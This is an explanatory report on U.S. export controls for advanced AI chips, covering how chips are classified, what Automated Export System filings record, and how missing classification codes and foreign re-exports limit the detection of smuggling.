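# Tracking Advanced AI Chips After Export: How Gaps in Shipment and Classification Records Limit Enforcement

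## What are the controls on AI chips, and why does enforcing them depend on records?

U.S. export controls require government permission to send the most powerful AI chips to certain countries and companies. The first controls, introduced in October 2022, mainly targeted China. Companies train and run large AI systems on thousands of these chips at once, and U.S. officials argue that China could use the chips to modernize its armed forces, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage.

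The rules have slowed the trade without stopping it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. All such figures are extrapolated from known cases.

### The agency and its vocabulary

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It regulates exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, describes how the controls work.

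A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review the exporter's application, and BIS must decide within 90 days or refer the matter to the President. For some destinations, the officials start from a "presumption of denial", so the applicant must produce enough evidence to change their minds.

A license exception lets any exporter who meets its conditions ship without a license. GAO describes two that matter for chips. Notified Advanced Computing requires the exporter to tell BIS about the planned shipment and wait up to 25 days for an answer. Advanced Computing Authorized lets the exporter put the exception's label on the transaction and ship without notifying BIS beforehand. If the exporter has misjudged the chip or the buyer, officials then have no application on file to compare with the shipment.

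Whether an exporter needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The item is identified by its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a short code that refers to an entry on the U.S. control list. The main entry for AI chips is 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips. An item that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not named on the list is designated EAR99, and exporters can ship most EAR99 goods to most places without a license.

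Some goods, such as encryption hardware, were already listed under other codes before BIS wrote the AI-chip entries. When one of these products contains a 3A090-grade chip, it keeps its old code with ".z" added, such as 5A992.z. A server full of controlled chips can therefore be shipped legally under a code other than 3A090 or 4A090, and a search of the records for only those two codes would miss it.

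### How a chip comes under 3A090

The test is arithmetic. BIS measures a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of an AI system's computation. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. In practice, one multiplies the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the number of bits.

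Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying that rate by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. The chip performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP at that length is the same. When a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

Nvidia also advertises a figure for the H100 that is twice as large because it assumes "sparse" data, where the chip can skip many of the zeros. BIS counts only dense operations, so it excludes this figure, which would double the TPP.

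The threshold of 4,800 appears in the text of 3A090 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in February 2025 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS rewrote much of the surrounding law in November 2026, but a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), does not list the threshold among the main changes.

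A less powerful chip also falls under the top tier of 3A090 if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the logic silicon in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a designer could avoid the top tier by splitting one large chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and selling them in bulk. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips somewhat below these thresholds. Chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers fall under neither tier.

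A customs officer cannot tell a chip's peak speed, or the market it was designed for, by looking at the board. BIS itself uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. The classification therefore starts with the designer's documents, and the firms that handle the chip later mostly have to copy it correctly.

### Who may buy the chips now

The controls on AI chips changed on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew a worldwide license requirement from the last days of the Biden administration. The requirement was part of a rule that the agency had never enforced.

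The remaining controls depend on where the chips are going and who owns the buyer. Exporters need a license to send these chips to most countries in the government's Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology, or that are under a U.S. arms embargo. China is in D:5. Exporters also need a license if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer's data center is. The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the controls because of the risk of diversion there, but exempts U.S.-owned buyers. A company in Germany or Japan can generally buy an H100 without a license, unless it appears on the Entity List (BIS's list of foreign parties that face extra license requirements) or the seller knows of a forbidden use.

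Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed some license applications for China case by case instead of presuming denial. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, as the H100 and its successor, the H200, do. It must be shipped from the United States after an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from the shipment. The quantity going to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The presumption of denial still applies if the same chip is shipped to China from a third country. Enforcement officials therefore need records to distinguish a lawfully exported H200 in China from an identical one that was exported unlawfully.

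Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, announced the halt on an earnings call on November 17. The licensed chips are still in China, which makes unlawful ones harder to spot.

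### From designer to data center

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes it. Most of the chips that American companies sell abroad are also made outside the United States. U.S. law still applies to them through what BIS calls foreign direct product rules. Under these rules, a chip made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on them, can be subject to the EAR wherever it goes.

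Suppose a server builder in Taiwan fits an H100 into a server and sells the server to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells it to a reseller in Malaysia, which sells it to a data center outside Kuala Lumpur. The shipments from Taiwan to Singapore and from Singapore to Malaysia are each a *re-export*, because the server moves from one foreign country to another. If the data center later sells the server to another Malaysian company, the sale is an *in-country transfer*, because the end user changes but the server stays in Malaysia. A change of end use within one country is also an in-country transfer.

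Neither is illegal in itself. *Diversion* means moving a controlled item to a destination, user or use that the rules do not allow. If the reseller sends the server on to Shenzhen without a license, that is diversion by re-export. If it hands the server to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur without a license, that is diversion by in-country transfer, even if the server never leaves the city.

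For years, BIS did not count it as an export when a foreign customer only rented remote use of a computer. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 opinion. The November rule restricts remote access through data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H100s.

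Each firm along the route keeps its own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the sales channels and the documents an auditor would want to see, and most of the following table is based on it.

| Stage | Typical firms | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Performance data sheet, sales contracts, customer files |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, specialist packaging firms | Files on the companies that order chips; reports to BIS on some of them |
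| Server building | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE | Purchase orders, invoices, serial numbers |
| Distribution | TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics | Contracts, invoices, buyers' statements about end use |
| Resale | Many small firms around the world | Invoices and customer files, of uneven quality |
| Transport | Airlines, shipping lines, freight forwarders | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data |
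| Use | Data-center operator | Receiving reports, inventory logs |

Some chips skip stages of the supply chain because customers buy directly from Nvidia or from the server builder. Distributors, however, rarely sell to the final customer. They rely on resellers, which are the hardest part of the chain to observe. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner that each transaction along the chain creates an opportunity for smuggling.

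The foundry's file is the newest of these records. The Bureau of Industry and Security created it in a January 2025 rule that sets out how foundries must vet new customers and report transactions with them. A foundry must also presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090 until someone on a short list of trusted parties attests otherwise. These requirements guard against a Chinese company ordering its own design through a front. They do little to help with an H100, because its designer is already known and the enforcement problems begin several sales later.

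By then the designer has little remaining responsibility. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the goods unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert them. But sellers must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not avoid learning the answers. The reseller is liable too, because the EAR apply to the goods no matter who holds them. Still, a small trading company in another country can be hard to reach, and its files are even harder to get without help from the local government.

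### Why records decide where officials look

BIS cannot inspect every shipment or visit every buyer, so officials have to choose which ones to check. Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency's budget as small and its technology as outdated, and they doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would make up the shortfall.

Feldgoise listed for Tavenner the sources officials choose from: trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' disclosures of their own violations, and the results of earlier end-use checks, which are visits by U.S. officials to foreign buyers. Only some of these are records, and a tip from a rival firm can open a case before anyone has looked at a shipping document. But a tip usually supplies only a name, so officials still have to find out what the company bought, who sold it and where the goods went.

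Even physical inspections depend on records, because inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a data center only if they already know which chips should be there. BIS can piece together a list from license applications and export filings, but, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, those show everything shipped to a buyer over time, not what is in the building today. The EAR's general recordkeeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Only data centers that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep such logs and report twice a year.

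Smugglers also forge documents and hide behind shell companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low for effectiveness and consider them useful mainly against people of modest skill. That rating seems right for documents as proof of where a chip is, but it is too low for documents as a guide to whom to visit. A forger has to make the invoice, waybill and customs declaration agree, even though some of them come from firms outside the scheme, and a mismatch is enough to justify a visit.

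However, someone has to compare the documents to notice a discrepancy, and most documents stay in company files until an official asks for them. The main exception is the AES filing, the electronic declaration that an exporter or its agent files in the government's Automated Export System before goods leave the United States. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all read it.

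## What does a U.S. export filing record, and when is the classification code missing?

An AES filing is the exporter's own account of a sale. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 758*, the part of the EAR on clearing goods for export, it is a statement to the U.S. government that the transaction took place as described. BIS uses the filings to enforce export controls and the Census Bureau uses them to compile trade statistics, so the form includes fields for both purposes.

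The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2026) normally require filing at least 24 hours before loading for sea cargo and two hours before scheduled departure for air cargo. AES returns a confirmation number when it accepts a filing, and the carrier may not load the goods without that number or a stated reason for not having one. Chips are light and expensive and usually travel by air, so officials who want to stop a shipment based on its filing may have only two hours.

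### What the filing records

The table shows the main fields for an invented sale. A company in Texas sells ten servers, each containing eight H100s, to a reseller in Germany. The sale needs no license.

| Field | Entry | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. seller | Name, tax number, address where the goods start their journey | Who made the servers |
| Ultimate consignee | The German reseller, marked "reseller" | The reseller's customer |
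| Country of ultimate destination | Germany | Any later re-export that the seller does not know about |
| Tariff code | 8471.50, plus four more digits | How powerful the chips are |
| Description | "Servers with H100 accelerators" | Little, if the filer is honest and precise |
| Quantity and weight | 10 units, 1,300 kg | The number of chips inside |
| Value | $3 million | What the next buyer will pay |
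| License code | C33, "no license required" | Whether the buyer's ownership makes a license necessary |
| ECCN | 4A090 | Whether the code is right |

Other fields record the port, the carrier, the date, any foreign agent who handles the goods on the way, and whether either the seller or the consignee owns at least 10 percent of the other.

The filing covers only what the seller knows when the goods leave. If the foreign buyer is a reseller and the seller does not know who the end user will be, the Census Bureau accepts the reseller as the "ultimate" consignee. A complete and accurate filing can therefore name a warehouse where the servers will stay for only a week. Under the regulations, filers should take special care before reporting Canada, Mexico, Panama, Hong Kong, Belgium, the United Arab Emirates, the Netherlands or Singapore as the final destination, because U.S. goods often move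 on from there.

The form has no field for a chip's serial number. BIS requires the manufacturer, model, caliber and serial number for certain temporary exports of firearms, and exporters of used cars must report the vehicle identification number, but exporters of AI servers have no similar duty. An investigator who finds a server in Shenzhen can't match its serial number to an AES record and has to go to the sellers' invoices. The quantity field doesn't show how many chips were shipped, since a server containing eight H100s counts as one unit.

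### Who must file, and who must give the ECCN

Exporters must file for all physical goods unless an exemption applies. The exemption for small shipments covers goods under a single tariff code that are worth $2,500 or less in total, when one seller sends them to one consignee on one ship, truck or aircraft. If a crate holds $4,000 of servers and $2,000 of cables, which have different tariff codes, the exporter has to report only the servers.

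The $2,500 exemption does not apply to goods that need a BIS license, shipments to embargoed countries such as Cuba, or sales involving companies on BIS's Unverified List, which names foreign firms whose legitimacy the agency could not confirm. The exemption rarely matters for AI chips, since an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Some chips have no AES record because they never pass through the United States.

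The tariff code is mandatory on nearly every filing, but the Census Bureau calls the ECCN a "conditional" field. Whether the exporter must fill it in depends on the legal basis for the export and on why BIS controls the item. The table follows Part 758 as it stood in October 2025.

| Legal basis for the export | ECCN field |
|---|---|
| BIS license | ECCN required |
| License exception | ECCN required, apart from some goods that were in the United States only temporarily |
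| No license required; BIS controls the item for more than anti-terrorism reasons | ECCN required |
| No license required; anti-terrorism controls only; going to China, Russia or Venezuela | ECCN required |
| No license required; anti-terrorism controls only; going anywhere else | May be blank |
| No license required; item is EAR99 | "EAR99", or generally blank |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) clarified that exporters enter "EAR99" in the classification code field when they ship an unlisted item under a license or license exception.

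Anti-terrorism controls are the lightest on the list and mainly restrict sales to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Many everyday electronics are subject only to these controls, including general components under 3A991 and ordinary computers under 4A994. A company can send thousands of office computers to Mexico and lawfully leave the ECCN field empty in each filing.

The permission to leave the field blank does not cover AI chips. BIS controls 3A090 and 4A090 for "regional stability" as well as anti-terrorism, so the exporter of an H100 has to enter the code even when the sale needs no license, as in the German example. But the permission fills the records with lawful blanks, so an empty field could mean that the box holds an office computer or an H100 whose exporter skipped the code.

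The stricter rule for China, Russia and Venezuela dates from April 2020, and BIS required full compliance from September 27 of that year. Exporters must now file for any listed item going to those countries, whatever its value, unless it qualifies for a license exception meant for governments and international organizations. They must also give the ECCN, even for an item controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China under this rule, but the filing may still show Hong Kong as the destination, so an analyst looking for missing ECCNs on shipments to China has to search both destinations.

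Even this rule depends on the exporter's own classification. The Census Bureau's *Census Clarification on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Mandatory Filing Requirements* (2020) gives the example of a person sending a $1,000 item to China who checks whether it has an ECCN, concludes that it is EAR99, and so does not have to file. If that conclusion is wrong, the government receives neither the filing nor the correct code. An exporter who made the same mistake with a shipment of H100s would still have to file because of the shipment's value, but the filing would read "EAR99".

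### Permission, mistake and intent

A blank that the rules allow needs no further explanation. Mistakes are harder to find, and the filing process gives them several openings.

The filer is often a freight forwarder who has never seen the product's data sheet. Both agencies let filers reasonably rely on information from others in the sale. In a "routed" export, the foreign buyer hires an American agent to handle the shipment and the filing. If the buyer has also agreed to determine whether a license is needed, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the U.S. seller to supply the ECCN, or enough technical detail to determine it, when the buyer or agent asks, but an agent who does not ask may guess the code.

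The ".z" codes, which cover products that contain controlled chips but that BIS lists under other entries, are even easier to misreport. According to Census Bureau guidance, the ECCN field takes only five characters: a digit, a letter and three digits. That leaves no room for ".z", so the exporter must type it at the start of the description field. If the exporter forgets, a server containing controlled chips appears in the records as plain 5A992, the code for mass-market encryption products. Ordinary 5A992 goods are subject only to anti-terrorism controls, so a filer who has overlooked the ".z" may conclude that the ECCN field can stay empty, leaving a record with neither the ECCN nor the ".z".

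Exporters who are unsure of the correct code can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for it. Software may soon do more of the classification work. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers language models for the task.

Other exporters know the right code but enter a false one. Under the Census rules, a person who knowingly submits false information through AES faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, which is less than the price of one H100. A false statement can also violate the EAR, and willful violations of export-control law carry up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have alleged false declarations in several chip-smuggling cases.

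The form alone does not show whether a filer entered "EAR99" by mistake or to deceive. To find out, investigators need the documents behind the filing. Everyone involved in an export must keep these for five years, and BIS, Customs and the Census Bureau can demand invoices, orders, packing lists and correspondence. An American exporter or forwarder cannot safely ignore such a demand, though a foreign buyer may. A suspicious blank is best treated as a reason to request these documents.

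### What AES checks before it accepts a filing

AES automatically tests each filing and sends the filer a response. The Census Bureau's *AES Response Messages* describes the types. A "fatal" error means AES has rejected the filing, and the exporter must correct it before shipping. A "warning" means AES has accepted the filing, but the exporter must correct it within four days. A "verify" message flags something unlikely, which the exporter may confirm or correct. A "compliance alert" means the exporter has probably broken a reporting rule, such as by filing late.

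Several fatal errors bear on classification:

- AES rejects an ECCN that is not in the five-character pattern, as the Census Bureau's *Tips on How to Resolve AES Response Messages* (2022) explains.
- It rejects an empty ECCN field if the license code requires ECCN. The Census Bureau's *Tips on How to Resolve AES Response Messages* (2024) listed this among the most frequent messages of November 2024.
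- It rejects a tariff code that does not exist, according to the Census Bureau's *How to Resolve Common AES Response Messages*.

AES also checks whether the entries are compatible. Each license exception, including *Advanced Computing Authorized*, has its own code, and AES lists the entries allowed with that code. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C73* (2025), a notice to filers, gives the list for C73, the code for an AI-chip exception in the Biden-era rule that BIS has since withdrawn. AES accepted C73 only with certain ECCNs, including 3A090.a, 4A090.a and the ".z" codes, and only for 18 foreign destinations. A filer who combined C73 with Malaysia would have received a fatal error.

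For shipments under C33, "no license required", the corresponding test is response code 66Q, which is triggered when the EAR require a license or an exception for that ECCN and destination. The Census Bureau's *Automated Export System Updates for No License Required (NLR) Filings* (2021) announced it as a compliance alert, which exporters began to receive on January 13, 2022. For six months, they could still ship after receiving the alert. The Census Bureau's *Automated Export System Updates for No License Required (NLR) Filings* (2022) then made it a fatal error from July 13.

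If an exporter enters 3A090, China and C33, AES rejects the filing. An honest exporter would realize that the chips need a license and apply for one, but a dishonest exporter could change 3A090 to EAR99 and refile. The new filing would not trigger 66Q, because most EAR99 goods can go to China without a license. Changing the destination to Japan would work too. Rejected filings do not go on file, so unless the agencies keep a separate log of failed attempts, an analyst can find only the second version. Such a log would be useful because the agencies could question exporters who changed 3A090 to EAR99 within minutes.

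AES also has difficulty checking whether a blank field is allowed under C33. Outside China, Russia and Venezuela, exporters may leave the field blank if the item is EAR99 or has only anti-terrorism controls, but whether an item qualifies depends on the missing classification.

The test also checks the destination country but not who owns the buyer. If one exporter ships H100s to a Chinese company's German subsidiary without the required license, and another ships them lawfully to a German-owned company, both filings show 3A090, Germany and C33. The test cannot distinguish them because the form has no field for the consignee's parent company. In Malaysia's case, the controls exempt U.S.-owned buyers, so AES would stop lawful sales if it blocked every 3A090 filing for Malaysia under C33, and would miss unlawful ones if it accepted them all.

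AES checks licensed exports more closely because it can compare the filing with a license on file. It adds up the value shipped under each license. Starting September 25, 2026, AES was scheduled to reject any filing that took the total above 110 percent of the licensed value, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Update to AESTIR Appendix A*. Previously, the exporter received only a "verify" message.

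No automatic check establishes what a shipment contains. AES can reject "3A09" as badly formed but accept "3A991", the wrong code, for a crate of H100s. Under the January rule in the Federal Register (2026), a laboratory review compares licensed chips for China with their paperwork, but it applies only to exporters who have already told the government what they are selling.

### Why a tariff code is no substitute

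When the classification code is missing, one workaround is to search by tariff code, which almost every filing has. U.S. exporters use a ten-digit number from Schedule B, the Census Bureau's list of export codes, though they can usually use the matching number from the import tariff instead. The first six digits come from the international Harmonized System, so a customs officer in Singapore or Malaysia will recognize them.

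The codes classify products by type and indicate little about performance. A chip's TPP does not affect which code it gets. AI hardware usually ships under one of four six-digit codes, depending on how fully assembled it is.

| Tariff code | Covers | AI hardware | Also includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | GPU chips before they go on a board | Chips for phones, cars and washing machines |
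| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Some GPU boards | Motherboards and memory modules |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some GPU boards and cards | Ordinary graphics and sound cards |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers | Ordinary office and web servers |

An H100 can thus change tariff codes three times between the chip factory and the data center while its export-control status stays the same. An analyst who wants to find every H100 has to search all four codes, each of which also covers a large trade in ordinary goods. The extra four digits narrow the categories somewhat, but they do not separate products at the 4,800 TPP threshold.

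An exporter can also enter the wrong tariff code, by mistake or on purpose. The description must be detailed enough for an official to verify the code, but that only helps if an official reads it. AES rejects codes that do not exist, but it will usually accept a valid code for the wrong product, perhaps with a "verify" message if the price or quantity is unusual for that code.

### Searching with and without the code

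A hypothetical example shows the effect of a missing code. Suppose exporters make 1,000 shipments of controlled AI servers in a year, and 100 of the filings lack the right ECCN. All 1,000 use the same tariff code, which appears on 50,000 filings in total.

A search by ECCN returns 900 filings, all for controlled shipments, but misses another 100. A search by tariff code finds all the controlled shipments, but it returns 50,000 filings, of which only one in 50 is controlled. Combining the searches does not help much. Setting aside the 900 filings with the right code leaves 49,100, and only about one in 491 of those is a missing controlled shipment. A team that examined 500 of them at random would expect to find about one.

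The shipments officials most want to find are those meant for diversion, and a person who exports chips from the United States to smuggle them has the strongest reason to avoid entering 3A090. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 controlled shipments lack the right code, and that 50 of the 1,000 are going to a forbidden buyer. If 40 of those 50 are among the 100 without the right code, the ECCN search finds 90 percent of the controlled shipments but only 20 percent of the diverted ones.

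The problem gets worse when officials choose which filings to inspect. Ten of the 900 coded filings are diversions, or one in 90. Among the other 49,100 filings, 40 are diversions, or about one in 1,230. An official who can inspect only a limited number will sensibly pick from the coded filings, even though four-fifths of the diversions are among the others.

Other fields on the same filing can help narrow the search. AI servers cost far more than ordinary ones, so an analyst can divide the declared value by the quantity and look for high unit values. Suppose 1,000 of the 49,100 filings show more than $100,000 per unit, and 30 of the 40 hidden diversions are among them. About one in 33 filings on that shorter list would be a diversion, a higher share than on the coded list. A smuggler can understate the value too, but then the filing has to match an invoice, a bank transfer and an insurance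 policy.

The claim that diverted shipments are the most likely to lack a true code is based on smugglers' motives, and nobody has published a measurement of it. The argument is strongest for smugglers who export the chips themselves, and much weaker when an honest American company sells to a reseller who later diverts them. In that case, the company correctly enters 4A090 and names the reseller, so an ECCN search finds the shipment but doesn't show that the chips will be diverted. How much a missing code matters therefore depends on what share of smuggling begins with a false U.S. filing rather than after a true one.

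### How often is the code missing?

Published figures are old and do not measure AI chips. The broadest come from GAO's *Analysis of Data for Exports Regulated by the Department of Commerce* (2006), which used AES data for 2004 and 2005. Of about $625 billion in exports subject to the EAR in 2005, exporters declared that about $70 billion was on the control list and $555 billion was EAR99. The totals leave out exports to Canada and the 4 percent of exports, by value, that companies still filed on paper.

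Computers, peripherals and semiconductors accounted for $58.7 billion of the goods that exporters declared as EAR99, or unlisted, and shipped without a license, just behind industrial machinery. That was roughly four times the combined total of about $15 billion for unlicensed exports under the three largest control-list entries for computers and electronic components, 4A994, 3A991 and 3A001.

Most of those EAR99 declarations may have been correct. GAO added up what exporters declared and did not test whether they had classified their goods properly, so its figures cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Its two categories also account for the whole $625 billion, so GAO must have counted filings with a blank ECCN field in one of them, most likely EAR99. The figures do indicate how large the volume of unlisted exports was 17 years before the AI-chip entries existed.

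The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statistics of U.S. Exports under Export Control Reform* (2017) gives a figure for missing classification codes. It covers military and space goods that the government had moved from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce list. Exporters shipped about $19.6 billion worth of these goods between October 2013 and March 2017, and the agency's chart shows $18.0 million under the label "C60 without ECCN".

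Filings without an ECCN made up less than 0.1 percent of the total, but about 2 percent of the trade in which they could occur, which is unlicensed exports of minor items in paragraphs ending in ".y". BIS put those exports at $837.1 million. The license code C60 covers only these items, the least sensitive of these goods, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Updated ACE AESTIR Appendix F Posted on CBP.gov* (2017).

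BIS could count those blanks only because exporters use license code C60 just for goods on the list, so BIS knew the goods were listed even when the ECCN field was empty. It can't identify an H100 that way if the chip is filed under C33 with an empty field, since C33 covers everything from soybeans to office computers. The 2 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the ECCN is missing for AI chips, and it is probably too low if smugglers are among the filers.

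Neither BIS nor the Census Bureau appears to have published a newer figure for the share of filings without an ECCN. The 2024 notice that listed "ECCN Missing" as a frequent error gave no count. It referred to filings that AES had rejected, so it shows that exporters often leave out the code but not how often AES accepts a filing without it.

Outside researchers cannot count the blank and EAR99 entries because the filings are confidential by law. But the agencies may use the filings to prepare statistics, and the Secretary of Commerce can release more information if secrecy would harm the national interest. The Commerce Department could publish these counts for each of the four tariff codes without naming any exporter.

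## Which movements of AI chips leave no U.S. filing?

Exporters file in AES when goods leave the United States, but many AI chips never enter the country. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and companies such as Foxconn and Quanta build them into servers in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere. A server can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data center without crossing the U.S. border. AES will have no record of that shipment, even if the sale is lawful and every company involved is honest.

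The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities* lists eleven situations in which a company must file, all of them exports from the United States. The person filing must also be in the United States when filing. A reseller that sends servers from Singapore to Malaysia therefore does not have to file, and could not do so from an office in Singapore.

The table applies these rules to an H100 server. It also draws on the Census Bureau's *A Quick Guide to Title 15, Part 30 Foreign Trade Regulations*, a summary whose examples date from 2008.

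| Movement | AES filing? |
|---|---|
| Texas to Germany | Yes |
| Texas to Canada, for use there | Only if the sale needs a license |
| Taiwan to Singapore | No |
| Singapore to Malaysia | No |
| From one company to another within Malaysia | No |
| Taiwan to Chile, changing planes in Miami | Only if the sale needs a license |
| Taiwan to a U.S. testing laboratory, then to China under license | Yes, for the second leg |

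Canada is the main gap for goods that do start in the United States. An American company that sells servers to a firm in Toronto normally files nothing unless the sale needs a license or the servers are bound for a third country. The Census Bureau counts this trade from Canadian import data, which have tariff codes but no ECCNs. A smuggler who can pass for a Canadian data-center company could receive American-built servers without any record in AES.

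### How U.S. law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still apply to these chips through the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The version of the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in April 2026 covered a foreign-made item only if it met both a product test and a destination test.

The product test has two parts:

- **How the item was made.** It must be the "direct product" of certain technology or software that is subject to the EAR. Alternatively, it must come from a plant that is itself the direct product of such U.S. technology or software, or whose essential equipment is.
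- **What the item is.** It must fall under 3A090, 4A090 or one of the ".z" codes, or be certain related technology.

An H100 passes easily. Its designers use American software, TSMC's factories depend on American machines, and the chip falls under 3A090.

The destination test excludes almost nothing. It requires only that the seller know the item is going to "any location worldwide", or that it will go into a computer or other product that is not EAR99 and is itself going anywhere in the world.

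A chip that passes both tests is subject to the EAR, so a seller abroad needs a license in the same cases as a seller in the United States. A reseller in Singapore who sends the chip to Shenzhen without a license breaks the same regulations as an exporter in Texas would, but only the exporter in Texas has to file a declaration with the U.S. government before shipping.

The missing filings also make it hard to measure what happened while the rules were in doubt. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes one such period. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere. In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the Biden administration's worldwide rule, and in May 2025 it said it would not enforce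 that rule's new requirements. Companies could not tell whether the older requirement had lapsed too, until BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it applied. AES data cannot show how many Taiwan-built servers, if any, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought during that year.

### How much of the trade does AES cover?

AES coverage is the number of controlled chips exported from the United States divided by the number that foreign buyers receive. Neither number is public. BIS could estimate the first from the filings it holds, but it would miss chips whose filings have missing or false codes. Outsiders have only export statistics by tariff code, which don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

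Production data do not establish the second number. Trade-press estimates often credit Taiwanese companies with about 90 percent of the world's AI servers, but that figure is based on who owns the factories, and the same companies also build servers in Mexico and the United States.

Sales figures can also mislead about where chips go. Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 attributed 18 percent of revenue to Singapore because customers were billed there, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue.

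AES may well miss a large part of the trade, since most production and many of the buyers are in Asia, but these figures are not enough to estimate what percentage it misses.

The Automated Export System (AES) should fully cover one small part of the trade, the H200s that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses for China. BIS's January 2026 rule requires these chips to be tested in the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan must go there first, and its export to China is then recorded in AES. BIS expected the rule to produce only about 100 more license applications a year. BIS could in principle route more foreign-made chips through the United States to bring them into AES, but the delay and freight costs would be hard to justify for sales to Japan.

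Smuggling probably depends on the movements that leave no U.S. filing. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They modeled the two routes they thought most likely for large-scale smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large lots from server builders or chip makers, and re-export some of the chips.

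The unlawful step in both routes is a re-export, which leaves no AES filing. The re-export is an assumption of the model, so the estimate isn't evidence that most smuggling happens this way. Grunewald and Fist also think most EAR violations probably occur abroad, in places such as Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan. This fits the way the chips are sold, but nobody has tested it against a full set of cases.

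### What other records exist?

Foreign governments and private companies hold most of the records of these movements.

| Record | What it can show | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customs declaration | Declared goods, tariff code, value, sender and receiver | That country's customs service, and U.S. officials if it shares the data |
| BIS license file | What BIS allowed, and for whom | BIS and the departments that review applications |
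| Company sales records | Buyer, quantity, often serial numbers | The company, and BIS if it can enforce a demand |
| Warranty and repair records | Who has a given serial number later on | The manufacturer or repairer, and BIS if it can enforce a demand |
| Foundry reports | Chips sold to certain designers | BIS, and some congressional leaders on request |

Foreign customs declarations are the nearest equivalent to an AES filing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2012), published a decade before the AI-chip controls, describes how the Commerce Department assessed the risk of diversion for goods on the control list by combining AES filings with the international customs data it had.

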